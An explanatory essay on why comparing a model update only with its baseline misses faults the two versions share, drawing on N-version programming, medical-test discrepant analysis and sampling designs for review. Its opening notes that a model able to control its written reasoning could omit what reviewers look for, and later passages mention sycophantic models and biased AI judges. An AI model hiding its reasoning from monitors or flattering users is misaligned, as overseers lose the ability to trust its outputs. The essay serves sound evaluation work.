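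A model that can control well what it writes in its reasoning could leave out whatever a reviewer is looking for. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its reasoning unusually well, better than any model current in October 2026. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the benchmark that measures this ability did not yet exist.

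## Faults that both versions share

In those cases the versions differed somewhere, even if people misread the difference. When both versions have the same fault, their outputs match, so reviewers have no difference to examine. A team can reasonably expect such faults to be rare only if the versions' errors are close to independent, because then both versions would seldom make the same mistake on the same input.

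Let e₁ and e₂ be the two error rates. Then

P(both wrong) = e₁ × e₂ + covariance

The product of the two error rates is the share of inputs that both versions would get wrong if their errors were independent. The covariance is the difference between the actual share and that product, and it is positive if one version tends to fail where the other does. In the pool of 10,000 yes-or-no decisions, the error rates are 10% and 9%, so independence predicts 90 inputs that both versions get wrong. The actual number is 800, so the covariance is 0.08 − 0.009 = 0.071, or 710 more inputs than independence predicts.

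Gorbett and colleagues write the covariance in terms of ρ, the correlation between the two sets of errors:

covariance = ρ × √(e₁(1 − e₁)) × √(e₂(1 − e₂))

In the example, ρ is 0.83. Its maximum at these error rates is 0.94, which it would reach if the baseline also made all 900 of the candidate's errors.

If the versions' errors were independent, they would agree on 8,280 inputs and be wrong on 90 of those, or about 1%, so agreement would be good evidence that an answer was right. In the example, they agree on 9,700 inputs and are wrong on 800 of those, so agreement with the baseline lowers the chance of an error only from 9% to 8.2%.

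When an update changes far fewer answers than the baseline gets wrong, the two versions must share most of the baseline's errors, however the developer made the update. If the baseline is wrong on 10% of inputs and the candidate changes only 3% of the answers, the candidate must repeat the baseline's wrong answer on at least 7% of inputs.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Software engineers once hoped that programmers working separately would make independent errors. In *N-version programming*, several programmers write the same program, and a computer runs every version on each input and uses the majority's answer. In the 1980s, the Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps. Some engineers also wanted to test pairs of programs on huge numbers of inputs and treat the output as correct wherever the two agreed.

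Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written separately from the same specification fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students could not discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program because a common set might have removed the faults that the programs shared.

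Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs. For each input, they compared 241 results from each program with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 results was wrong.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1% of the total. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, when about 127 would be expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

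To test whether chance could explain the gap, Knight and Leveson calculated

z = (K − nP) ÷ √(nP(1 − P))

where n is the number of tests, K is the number on which at least two programs failed, and P is the probability of that happening if failures are independent. A value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence. They got 100.51.

In one pair of programs, the one from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and the one from California failed on all of them. If the two programs failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would be less than one.

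Still, separate programs exposed many of each other's errors. On about 92% of the inputs that caused any failure, only one of the 27 programs failed, although the worst program caused many of those failures. A majority vote among three programs cut the average failure rate from about seven in 10,000 to four in 100,000, but the rate would have fallen to about one in a million if the programs had failed independently.

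The same mistake did not always make programs fail on the same inputs. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong result when a computer rounds numbers. This caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but only eight inputs made more than one of these programs fail. In another case, students allowed for only one of the two angles, 0° and 180°, at which three points lie on a straight line. This made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37 of those same inputs.

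### Inputs that are hard for everyone

The students had worked separately, so copying cannot explain why their programs failed together. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, offer another reason. Let θ(x) be the share of possible programmers whose program would fail on input x. Two programmers who work separately both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

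P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the rate at which two programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, and otherwise it raises the rate of shared failures. Suppose the average failure rate is 10%. If every input causes 10% of programs to fail, two programs fail together on 1% of inputs. If 80% of inputs cause no failures and the other 20% each cause half of all programs to fail, the average is still 10%, but two programs fail together on 5% of inputs.

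*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood, 2004) describes a later extension to teams that use different methods. Inputs that are hard with one method may be easy with another. The variance then becomes a covariance, which can be negative, so two such programs could in principle fail together less often than independent ones.

A candidate built on its baseline is a worse case than any of these. In the theory, two programs are independent once the input is fixed, so difficulty is the only thing that links them. A candidate may also repeat an unusual mistake on an easy input because it inherited that mistake. Its covariance with the baseline therefore has two parts:

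covariance = part due to shared difficulty + part due to inheritance

Popov and Littlewood also consider engineers who repeatedly compare two programs and repair the faults that the differences reveal. In the worst case, whenever both programs fail on an input, they give the same wrong output. The repairs then make each program more reliable but don't change which inputs both fail on. In the 10,000-input example, a team that repaired all 100 losses would reduce the candidate's errors from 900 to 800. The baseline would make the same 800 errors, so comparing the two versions would not expose them.

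### The dispute over the experiment

Knight and Leveson's result annoyed advocates of N-version programming, chiefly Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and some of his former students. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* quotes their objections at length. The critics called the work a casual classroom exercise with no required development method. They thought 200 acceptance tests were too few and a six-page specification was too small. In a later UCLA experiment, six teams wrote flight-control software from a 64-page specification. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical.

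The reply is persuasive on most of this. The UCLA researchers had not tested independence, because they counted identical faults in the code rather than how often programs failed on the same input. Programs with quite different faults can still fail together. The students' programs also failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment that published failure rates. The 64-page specification prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the teams less room to differ.

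Better evidence comes from NASA, which had 20 programs written by a method close to UCLA's. According to the reply, the researchers again rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently. Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991) published that work as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Its authors included both Knight and John Kelly, one of the critics.

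One objection that matters for disagreement review is that Knight and Leveson counted two programs as failing together even if their wrong outputs differed. They answered that a control system with no majority has failed anyway. That is fair for a control system, but a reviewer comparing the two outputs would notice the difference. The number of joint failures is therefore an upper limit on the failures that comparing two programs would miss.

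Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion about N-version programming to the one problem they had studied. Butler and Finelli go further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems require. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out that the technique has recently attracted new interest because language models write programs cheaply.

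### How often language models make the same error

Language models from different companies also give the same wrong answer more often than they would by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the other, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

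Two models with the same developer gave the same wrong answer more often, by about two percentage points on the first leaderboard and seven on the second. Sharing a base architecture added almost eight points on the second. Accuracy could have a larger effect than either. On the first leaderboard, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average gave the same wrong answer about 13 points more often than two models of average accuracy.

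Models from different developers can still make the same errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed. Those questions made up about 22% of the test. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked at the effect of ability more closely. Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the researchers corrected for this:

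similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how much two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. The observed agreement uses the probabilities the models give each option, so two nearly undecided models do not count as opposites. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy, and harder questions raised it only slightly.

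It is still unclear why better models make more similar mistakes. They may have learned from much the same text. *Correlated Errors* also acknowledges that some wrong options are closer to the truth than others, so accurate models are more likely to choose them when they err. Errors in the answer key could contribute too, because two accurate models would both give the right answer and both be marked wrong.

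Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families on true and false claims. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, they found that both models in a pair accepted a false claim 13.3% of the time, compared with the 9.3% that would be expected if their errors were independent. On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that both models in a typical pair accepted were false.

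They also trained *probes*, small classifiers that judge a claim from a model's internal activity instead of its answer. Probes shared fewer errors than the models' answers did, but only because they were more accurate. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that rate rose slightly. Disagreement between two probes exposed 39% to 43% of the more accurate probe's errors, depending on the type. This is far better than the 11% in the 10,000-input example, but it still misses most errors.

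A team may be able to predict, without labels, how much two models' errors overlap. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* compared 38 models by compressing their answers to 100 open-ended prompts. If two answers take up much less space compressed together than separately, they share a lot of structure. The researchers corrected for length and the mix of characters. On all ten groups of benchmarks, models whose answers had less structure in common shared fewer wrong answers, though the average correlation was a modest −0.22. Groups of five models chosen for their differences gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups. Differences in meaning had no such benefit once the researchers accounted for structure.

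The choice of outputs to review can make errors look less shared than they are. In *From Outliers to Errors* (2026), four language models translated Buddhist texts from Pali into English, and reviewers judged only translations with a high "drift" score, which marked them as outliers. They found major errors in 150 passages, none of which had a major error from all four models. But they didn't judge 322 of the 600 translations of those passages, because the drift scores were too low. If several models had made the same unremarkable mistake, it could easily have been among those 322, as the researchers acknowledge.

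### Successive versions of one model

These experiments mostly compared models from different developers or different branches of a family. None was designed to measure how often a released model and its direct successor give the same wrong answer. The closest figure is the 97% for the two related Llama models.

Earlier work on updates and retraining allows a rough comparison. Sheng and Lu's counts for Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 show how often both versions were wrong, but not whether they chose the same wrong option. Zhou and colleagues' figures show the same for copies of RoBERTa-large fine-tuned with different random seeds.

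| Pair | Both wrong if errors were independent | Both wrong in fact | Correlation of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different open models judging false claims (Gorbett and colleagues) | 9.3% | 13.3% | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 on MMLU-Pro (Sheng and Lu) | 33.0% | 44.2% | 0.46 |
| Two fine-tuned copies on BoolQ (Zhou and colleagues) | 2.3% | about 12% | about 0.8 |

Three rows are limited evidence, especially since the tasks differ, but their order is consistent with models sharing more errors the more they have in common. A routine update to a deployed model is probably closer to the last row than to the first.

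*ProbeLLM* (2026) followed one developer's models over several generations, searching for questions that each model got wrong and grouping them by subject. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.2, the average error rate fell from 75% to 29% and the number of groups fell from 16 to five. To estimate the shared faults, a team would need to know how many of GPT-5.2's five groups were weaknesses that GPT-3.5 already had, and the totals alone do not show this.

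### What two versions have in common

The most obvious source of shared faults is inheritance, because a candidate that starts from the baseline's weights keeps any faults that further training does not fix. A model trained from scratch on the same data can also learn the same errors, for example from mislabelled medical images.

It is unclear how much shared data contributes to shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues trained the two probes (small classifiers) in each pair on separate halves of the labelled claims to see if their errors would become less alike. The correlation fell by only 0.04 for one type of probe and hardly changed for the other. However, the test separated only the probes' training data, and the underlying language models had already learned from whatever text their developers had in common.

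Two versions may also have learned from the same reward. If that reward favours long answers or flattery, both versions will tend to produce them, even though their weights differ. ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins spread partly in this way. Popov and Littlewood describe a similar problem in ordinary software. When a project gives every team the same wrong instruction about an unclear requirement, the teams can all make the same mistake even if they work in complete isolation.

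Some shared faults are outside the model. If a shop changes its return limit from 30 days to 14 but doesn't update its customer-service chatbot's instructions, both versions will give customers the wrong limit. A document search that never finds the latest price list, or a filter that cuts off the end of long answers, would affect both versions in much the same way.

The test software can also hide faults, because both versions should run through the same harness and a bug in it affects both sets of results. The bug that mixed zeros into V-JEPA 2's scores flipped eight tests from right under every setting to wrong under every setting, or the reverse. Huo and colleagues found it by reading the code.

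A fault can also stay hidden because nothing in the pool triggers it. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, one student's program failed on 607 of the million inputs because the student had forgotten to set a value. A program that fails that rarely has an 89% chance of passing 200 random tests. A larger pool is more likely to include such rare inputs, but it doesn't help if the source of the pool lacks a whole category of input. If a company collects its pool before it launches in Brazil, the pool may contain no Portuguese at all, and reviewers would not find out if both versions gave bad advice in Portuguese.

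Finally, an automated judge may make the same mistakes as the models it judges. *Correlated Errors* tested this by using one model's answers as the answer key for others. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated more accurate models because it rejected right answers to questions it had answered wrongly itself.

Goel and colleagues found a similar bias when judges read written answers. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model got 51% right, against 41% for Qwen2.5-7B. All nine judges favoured models similar to themselves, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy.

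A model that judges an update can overlook a fault it shares with both versions. If the judge shares a mistaken belief with the baseline and the candidate corrects that belief, the judge may also record the correction as a loss. Adding judges may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Kohli that nine leading models used as judges provided only about as much independent information as two.

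### Ten updates, each slightly worse

A fault that enters gradually can end up in both versions before any comparison detects it. Suppose a model starts at 90% accuracy and each of ten updates lowers it by half a percentage point. The team compares each candidate with the current version and blocks any update that lowers accuracy by one point or more. This check blocks none of the ten updates, and accuracy falls to 85%.

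| Update | Accuracy | Change from previous version (points) | Change from original (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.5% | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 89.0% | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| 3 | 88.5% | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| 5 | 87.5% | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| 10 | 85.0% | −0.5 | −5.0 |

All ten updates pass. With 3% churn and a fresh pool of 10,000 inputs each time, a typical comparison would find 125 wins and 175 losses, a net drop of half a point. A team that reviewed all 300 disagreements could tell that the decline was probably real, but its rule would still allow the update. Chance variation would push the measured drop past one point at least once in only about 2% of such ten-update series.

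By the tenth update, the baseline makes 1,450 errors per 10,000 inputs. The candidate corrects 125 of them, repeats the other 1,325 and adds 175 new ones. The original model made only 1,000 errors, so at least 325 of the repeated errors must be regressions from earlier updates that are now in the agreement set.

Small changes don't always add up like this. If each update were equally likely to raise or lower accuracy by half a point, ten updates would typically leave accuracy about 1.6 points above or below where it started. Steady decline is more likely when the updates share a cause, such as a flawed reward that every version learns from, because each update may then push the model in the same direction.

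Also comparing each candidate with the original model would trigger the alarm at the second update, and it need not take more reviews. By the earlier formula, detecting a half-point drop at 3% churn takes about 390 reviews. Over ten updates, churn relative to the original can reach at most 30%, because an answer that differs from the original must have changed at some step. The drop is also ten times as large, so even at 30% churn the team needs the same 390 reviews. If some answers changed more than once, churn is lower and the team needs fewer reviews.

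But the original model was itself wrong on 1,000 inputs, so comparing the tenth update with it won't reveal any of those errors that the update repeats, either.

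## Checking some agreements as well: lessons from medical testing and sampling

Medical laboratories have long faced the same problem when evaluating a new diagnostic test, because they often have to compare it with an older test that is itself sometimes wrong. If the two tests disagree about a sample, the laboratory runs a third to decide between them, but if they agree, it assumes that both are right. This shortcut is called *discrepant analysis*, and *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* (Lipman and Astles, 1998) describes it as widely used.

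The older test corresponds to the baseline, the new test to the candidate and the third test to the human reviewer. Besides comparing the two tests, laboratories wanted to answer the absolute question by finding the new test's *sensitivity*, the share of infected people it detects, and its *specificity*, the share of uninfected people it clears.

### Letting a coin decide

Suppose a laboratory runs both tests on 1,000 samples, and they disagree on 40.

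| | Older test positive | Older test negative |
|---|---|---|
| **New test positive** | 80 | 20 |
| **New test negative** | 20 | 880 |

The new test has a sensitivity of 80% (80 of 100) and a specificity of 97.8% (880 of 900) when judged by the older test. The laboratory tosses a coin for each of the 40 disputed samples and changes its record of who is infected to match. On average, half the tosses favor the new test, both among the 20 disputed samples the older test called positive and among the 20 it called negative. The new test's measured sensitivity rises to 90% (90 of 100) and its measured specificity to 98.9% (890 of 900), although the coin carries no information about infection.

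A toss that favours the new test turns a disagreement into an agreement, and a toss against it changes nothing. Nobody retests the agreements, so none of them can become a disagreement. The new test's apparent accuracy can therefore rise but can't fall. The US medical regulator, the FDA, also uses a coin flip to make this point in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007).

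A team updating a model would make the same mistake if it used the baseline's answers as an answer key and corrected the key only where the candidate disagreed. In the pool of 10,000 yes-or-no decisions, the candidate matches the baseline on 9,700, and reviewers side with the candidate on 200 of the other 300. The candidate would score 99%, although its real accuracy is 91%.

*Assessing the Accuracy of a New Diagnostic Test* (Alonzo and Pepe, 1998) shows the effect in real data. Researchers had tested 324 patients at clinics in China and Taiwan for chlamydia, using both a new test and the older method, cell culture. They used a third test, PCR, which looks for the bacterium's DNA, to decide the cases where the first two disagreed.

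| How the researchers decide who is infected | Infected patients whom the new test detected | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Culture alone | 20 of 23 | 87.0% |
| Culture, with PCR on the 10 disagreements | 24 of 26 | 92.3% |
| Culture or PCR positive, with PCR on everyone negative by culture | 24 of 29 | 82.8% |

Retesting the disagreements raised the new test's sensitivity by five percentage points. PCR then detected infections in two of the 294 patients who had tested negative on both earlier tests, and counting them lowered the sensitivity. The last row also counts as infected one patient who tested positive by culture but negative by PCR. Without that patient, the sensitivity would be 85.7%.

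Even a few shared errors can matter a great deal when the target is rare. Alonzo and Pepe calculate that nine infections among the 294 agreed negatives, a rate of 3%, would have cut the new test's sensitivity to 66.7% while barely changing its specificity. A team that updates a fraud detector or a content filter is in much the same position, since nearly all the agreements between versions are cases that both let through.

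### When the shortcut does little harm

Discrepant analysis had defenders. In *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates*, Green, Black and Johnson (1998) compared it with relying on culture alone, by modelling a new chlamydia test that detects infections culture misses. They found that discrepant analysis produced a small bias in specificity, generally less than culture alone did. For sensitivity, the result depended critically on whether culture ever gave a false positive.

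An invented example shows why. Of 10,000 people, 500 are infected. The new test detects 90% of infections and is negative for 99% of uninfected people, while culture detects 70% of infections. The two tests err independently. The laboratory uses a third test, which is always right, to retest only the samples that are positive on the new test and negative by culture.

| | True value | Judged by culture | After retesting |
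|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 99.0% | 97.6% | 99.0% |
| Sensitivity, if culture gives no false positives | 90.0% | 90.0% | 92.8% |
| Sensitivity, if culture gives 0.5% false positives | 90.0% | 79.4% | 84.6% |

Retesting corrects the specificity almost perfectly. It makes the sensitivity too high in one case and leaves it too low in the other, though the cases differ only in whether culture gives a false positive for one uninfected person in 200. Retesting never lowers a figure, but a higher figure may be closer to the truth or further from it. The defence is therefore sound for specificity in tests like this one, but it offers little assurance to a team that doesn't know its baseline's error rates.

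### What the regulator asks for and what laboratories do

The FDA's guidance includes a hypothetical trial of 220 people. The new test and the older one agree on 211 and disagree on nine. A third, reliable test agrees with the new test on eight of the nine. If the laboratory revises its records to match the third test, the two tests appear to agree on 99.5% of people, and the new test's sensitivity appears to be 97.8%. But both tests are wrong on seven of the 211 agreements, including six infections that both miss, and the new test's true sensitivity is 86.3%.

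The FDA therefore advises companies not to revise their results in this way. For unbiased estimates of sensitivity and specificity, it requires the deciding test to be the best available standard and to cover at least some of the agreements. Repeating either of the original tests doesn't help. By the same logic, a team learns little by using one of the two model versions to judge their disagreements.

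Retesting the disagreements can show how much more accurate one test is overall, although the guidance says it can show only which test is right more often. The new test was right in eight disagreements and wrong in one, so it is more accurate by seven in 220, or 3.2 percentage points. The differences in sensitivity and specificity remain unknown, because calculating them requires the number of infected people, which depends on the unchecked agreements.

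Agreement also depends on who takes the test. When the FDA quadruples the number of uninfected people in its example, agreement rises from 95.9% to 97.5%, although neither test has changed. Similarly, if a team adds easy questions to its pool, churn will probably fall even if both model versions stay the same.

Nearly two decades after the guidance, laboratories still publish revised figures. Farnsworth, Ren and colleagues (2026) evaluated a test that looks for 16 causes of brain infection in spinal fluid, in *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel*. Some of the researchers worked for the test's manufacturer. The panel detected 222 of the 260 infections found by the comparison methods, or 85.4%. The researchers then investigated the disagreements and removed 27 of the 38 apparent misses from the count, which raised the figure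 to 95.3%. They did not retest the roughly 25,900 results on which the methods agreed.

One of the 27 was a sample that had tested positive for the antigen of *Cryptococcus*, a fungus. Farnsworth and colleagues call the antigen test the preferred method for diagnosing that infection, yet the record was changed because a PCR test was negative. To their credit, they published both percentages and the outcome of every dispute, so readers can see the revision's effect.

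*Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* (Esteban, Salar-Vidal and colleagues, 2023) handled disagreements better. Further tests supported the new panel in 76 of 79 apparent false positives. The paper reported this result but did not use it to recalculate the panel's performance. Similarly, a team updating a model can publish the wins and losses without turning them into an accuracy figure.

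### Retesting a sample from every group

In *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999) show how to estimate accuracy without retesting every sample. The laboratory sorts its samples into four groups by the two tests' results and retests a random selection from each. For each group, it multiplies the share of retests that were positive by the size of the group, then adds up the results.

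Their example uses 3,000 invented samples and a third test that is always right. The last two columns follow from the proportions they give.

| Group | Samples | Retested | Retests that were positive | Estimated positives in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both tests positive | 1,800 | 200 | 190 | 1,710 |
| Only the new test positive | 600 | 200 | 80 | 240 |
| Only the older test positive | 200 | 200 | 30 | 30 |
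| Both tests negative | 400 | 200 | 30 | 60 |

The new test detected an estimated 1,950 of the 2,040 people with the condition, a sensitivity of 95.6%. Judged against the older test alone, its sensitivity would appear to be 90%. Discrepant analysis would give 98.6%, because it would count all 1,800 agreed positives as real and leave out the 60 cases among the agreed negatives. If the laboratory pooled its 800 retests without weighting them, the new test would appear to have detected 270 of 330 cases, or 82%.

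Hawkins and colleagues give a margin of error of 1.4 percentage points. They calculate that applying the third test directly to a random sample would take about 1,450 tests, instead of 800, to reach the same precision. They understate the saving because they rounded some intermediate values too early. Without that rounding, the margin is about 1.1 points, and the direct method would need about 1,900 tests.

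The laboratory could have narrowed the margin of error further, without doing more retests, by retesting more of the samples on which both tests were negative and fewer of those on which both were positive. About 69% of the remaining statistical variance comes from retesting only half of the 400 agreed negatives, where each positive found lowers the new test's estimated sensitivity.

Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, reviewed 209 articles on evaluating medical tests without a perfect standard. They note that experts typically advise against discrepant analysis, and say more research is needed to show whether sampling the agreements removes enough of the bias. Their doubt is about designs where the deciding test is imperfect. Random sampling solves the problem of unchecked agreements, but it can't correct a reviewer's mistakes.

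### Dividing 300 reviews

A team can apply the same method to a model update. In the 10,000-input example, it might spend 200 of its 300 reviews on the disagreement set and the other 100 on a random sample of the 9,700 agreements. About 8% of the agreements are shared faults, so the team should expect to find about eight. Each reviewed agreement stands for 97, which puts the total at roughly 800. The margin, at two standard errors, is

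2 × 9,700 × √(0.082 × 0.918 ÷ 100) ≈ 530

The true number of shared faults could therefore be from about 270 to 1,330. Even 270 is well above the 100 losses, so 100 reviews are enough to show that most of the candidate's errors are in cases where the versions agree.

The price is that the team finds fewer faults: about 67 losses and eight shared faults, instead of all 100 losses.

The table compares four ways to use the review budget. The candidate is 91% accurate overall, one percentage point more than the baseline, and the margins show how precisely each design would measure both figures for the pool.

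| Disagreements reviewed | Agreements reviewed | Margin on the gain (points) | Margin on the candidate's accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 0 | Accuracy could be anywhere from 2% to 99% |
| 200 | 100 | ±0.2 | ±5.3 |
| 100 | 200 | ±0.5 | ±3.7 |
| About 9, in a random sample of 300 | About 291 | ±2.0 | ±3.3 |

To estimate a total as precisely as possible, a team should divide its reviews in proportion to

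size of group × √(p × (1 − p))

where p is the share of faults in the group. Large groups need more reviews, and so do groups in which the fault rate is closer to one half, because their outcomes are harder to predict. If one group takes longer to review, the team should also divide by the square root of the time per review. A group of contracts that takes nine times as long per item should get a third as many reviews as it otherwise would.

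To estimate the candidate's accuracy, the rule assigns about 15 reviews to the disagreements and 285 to the agreements. This gives a margin of error of 3.2 points, hardly better than the 3.3 from a random sample, so sorting the pool by disagreement does little to improve this estimate. To estimate the gain in accuracy, the rule assigns every review to the disagreements.

A team that wants both answers has to split its reviews between disagreements and agreements. Settling the comparison first makes sense because it usually takes fewer reviews. In this example, reviewing about 100 disagreements is enough to show that the candidate is better. The remaining 200 reviews can go to the agreements, as in the third row of the table.

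The team doesn't know the fault rates in advance, but a rough guess is enough. If it expects 5% of agreements to be faults and the real figure is 20%, the square root in the rule changes only from 0.22 to 0.40. The team can also review 50 agreements first and use the results to divide the rest of the budget.

A team could split the agreement set into groups, such as medical questions and requests for poems, and review more of the medical questions because faults there do more harm. The overall estimate remains sound as long as the team samples at random within each group and weights each group's result by the group's size.

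### Faults too rare for a random sample

Suppose the team reviews 300 random agreements and finds no faults. If the true fault rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 1%. A fault rate of 1% is therefore still plausible, and in a set of 9,700 agreements it would mean about 97 shared faults.

The highest plausible rate after n clean reviews is about 3 ÷ n. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean reviews, and ruling out one above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. Few teams can do that much human review for each update, so a random sample of agreements can reveal common weaknesses but not dangerous advice that appears once in 50,000 answers.

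Reviewers' own mistakes set another limit. They will report a fault in a share of answers equal to

p × catch rate + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate

If reviewers catch 80% of faults and wrongly reject 2% of good answers, a true fault rate of 1% will appear to be 2.8%. Most of the reported faults won't be real. When the team knows both rates, it can correct the estimate:

p = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

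Here, that gives (2.8% − 2%) ÷ (80% − 2%), or 1%. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found seven methods that make similar corrections for medical tests when the accuracy of an imperfect standard is known. When faults are rare, though, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can change the result a lot. If the rate were really 2.5%, the true fault rate would be about 0.4%, less than half the estimate. Having a second person check every reported fault is usually better, and it takes little time when there are few reports.

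### Adding an older version or an unrelated model

To find rare faults, a team needs a way to pick out suspicious agreements. Transformation tests can do this without another model. A third set of answers can also help, and the best source for those answers depends on where the shared faults came from.

Comparing new versions with a fixed older one helps to find regressions that entered at an earlier update. In the example of two successive updates, the second repeated 80 of the 100 losses from the first. Suppose it also kept all 200 wins. The two newer versions then agree on 280 inputs where the original differs from both. If reviewers check only these inputs, 29% will be inherited regressions, compared with a fault rate of about 8% in a random sample of agreements.

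The team has to keep the original running, which may be impossible if an outside supplier withdraws it. Stored answers are cheaper but only cover old inputs. The right answers can also change. If a shop shortens its return period, the original chatbot will disagree with both newer versions because its answer is out of date.

A model from a different developer can expose some of the mistakes that the versions share. Suppose two versions agree on 9,700 inputs and are both wrong on 800 of them. The outside model repeats 300 of those mistakes and answers the other 500 inputs correctly, but it also makes 600 errors of its own where both versions are right. It would then disagree with the two versions on 1,100 of the 9,700 inputs. Reviewing a random 100 of those 1,100 would find about 45 shared mistakes, compared with about eight in a random 100 of all 9,700.

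The outside model can also improve the estimate of the total. It splits the agreements into 1,100 suspicious inputs and 8,600 others. The rule for dividing a budget assigns about 26 of the team's 100 reviews to the first group and 74 to the second. The margin on the number of shared faults then falls from about 530 to 425. If the team skipped the second group, it would again be assuming that agreement means correctness, this time among three models.

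This works less well the more the outside model makes the same errors as the two versions, and evidence on language models suggests that the overlap can be large. The team has to pay to run another model on the whole pool and may have to send private data to another company. If the outside model is much weaker, most of its disagreements will be its own mistakes.

### Planting faults

A team can find out how many faults its review process misses by adding some on purpose. Farnsworth and colleagues did something similar because some infections were too rare in their patients to provide enough positive samples. They made 1,154 positive samples by adding known amounts of bacteria, viruses or fungi to clean spinal fluid, and mixed them with negative samples so that the people running the tests did not know which were which.

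The panel detected about 98% of the planted infections, compared with 85.4% of the infections in patients before the researchers revised the record. Some of the gap may come from errors in the comparison methods. The researchers also warn that prepared samples may be less complex than real ones, even though more than half contained only twice the smallest amount the panel can reliably detect.

In a model review, the team can write 50 faulty answers and insert each as the output of both versions. A rule that selects only disagreements will send none of them to reviewers, which demonstrates the blind spot. If the team mixes the planted answers into the agreements that reviewers read, it can also estimate how often reviewers catch faulty answers. If they catch 40 of the 50, the estimate is 80%, give or take 11 percentage points.

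This takes 50 reviews and the time to write convincing mistakes. The catch rate applies only to faults like the planted ones. A wrong date inserted into a contract summary shows whether reviewers check dates, but not whether they would notice flattery. Planting also can't reveal a kind of fault that nobody on the team has thought of. The team must remove the planted answers before it counts real faults or trains the next candidate on reviewed outputs.

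### Learning from users

Users can report faults that nobody thought to plant, including those triggered by requests missing from the pool. They can also report faults that the old version shared. The reports are easy to collect, but someone has to sort them, and they arrive only after the fault has reached people.

User reports are a poor guide to how common a fault is. Ten complaints could come from 500 affected users if one in 50 complains, or from 10,000 if one in 1,000 does. People also report only what they notice and dislike. Someone who receives a plausible but wrong answer may never find out that it was wrong, and many users of the sycophantic version of GPT-4o rated its answers highly.

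Reports are more useful as leads. When a user reports a wrong refund policy, the team can search the pool for similar questions, review a random sample of them and estimate how often the fault occurs. It can then add the question to a fixed set of tests for every later version. This stops the fault from returning unnoticed to the agreement set, provided developers don't train the model on those exact questions.

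### Estimating what nobody found

*Capture-recapture* is a way to estimate the number of undiscovered faults from how much two searches overlap. Biologists use it to count fish: they catch and mark some, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. For two reviewers who search the same outputs,

total faults ≈ faults found by the first × faults found by the second ÷ faults found by both

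If one reviewer finds 60 faults, the other finds 50 and 30 are on both lists, the estimated total is 60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100. Together the reviewers found 80, so about 20 remain. The calculation needs no answer key, but both reviewers have to read the same material, which doubles the work. The estimate also covers only what they read, so if they see only disagreements, it leaves out faults that both model versions share.

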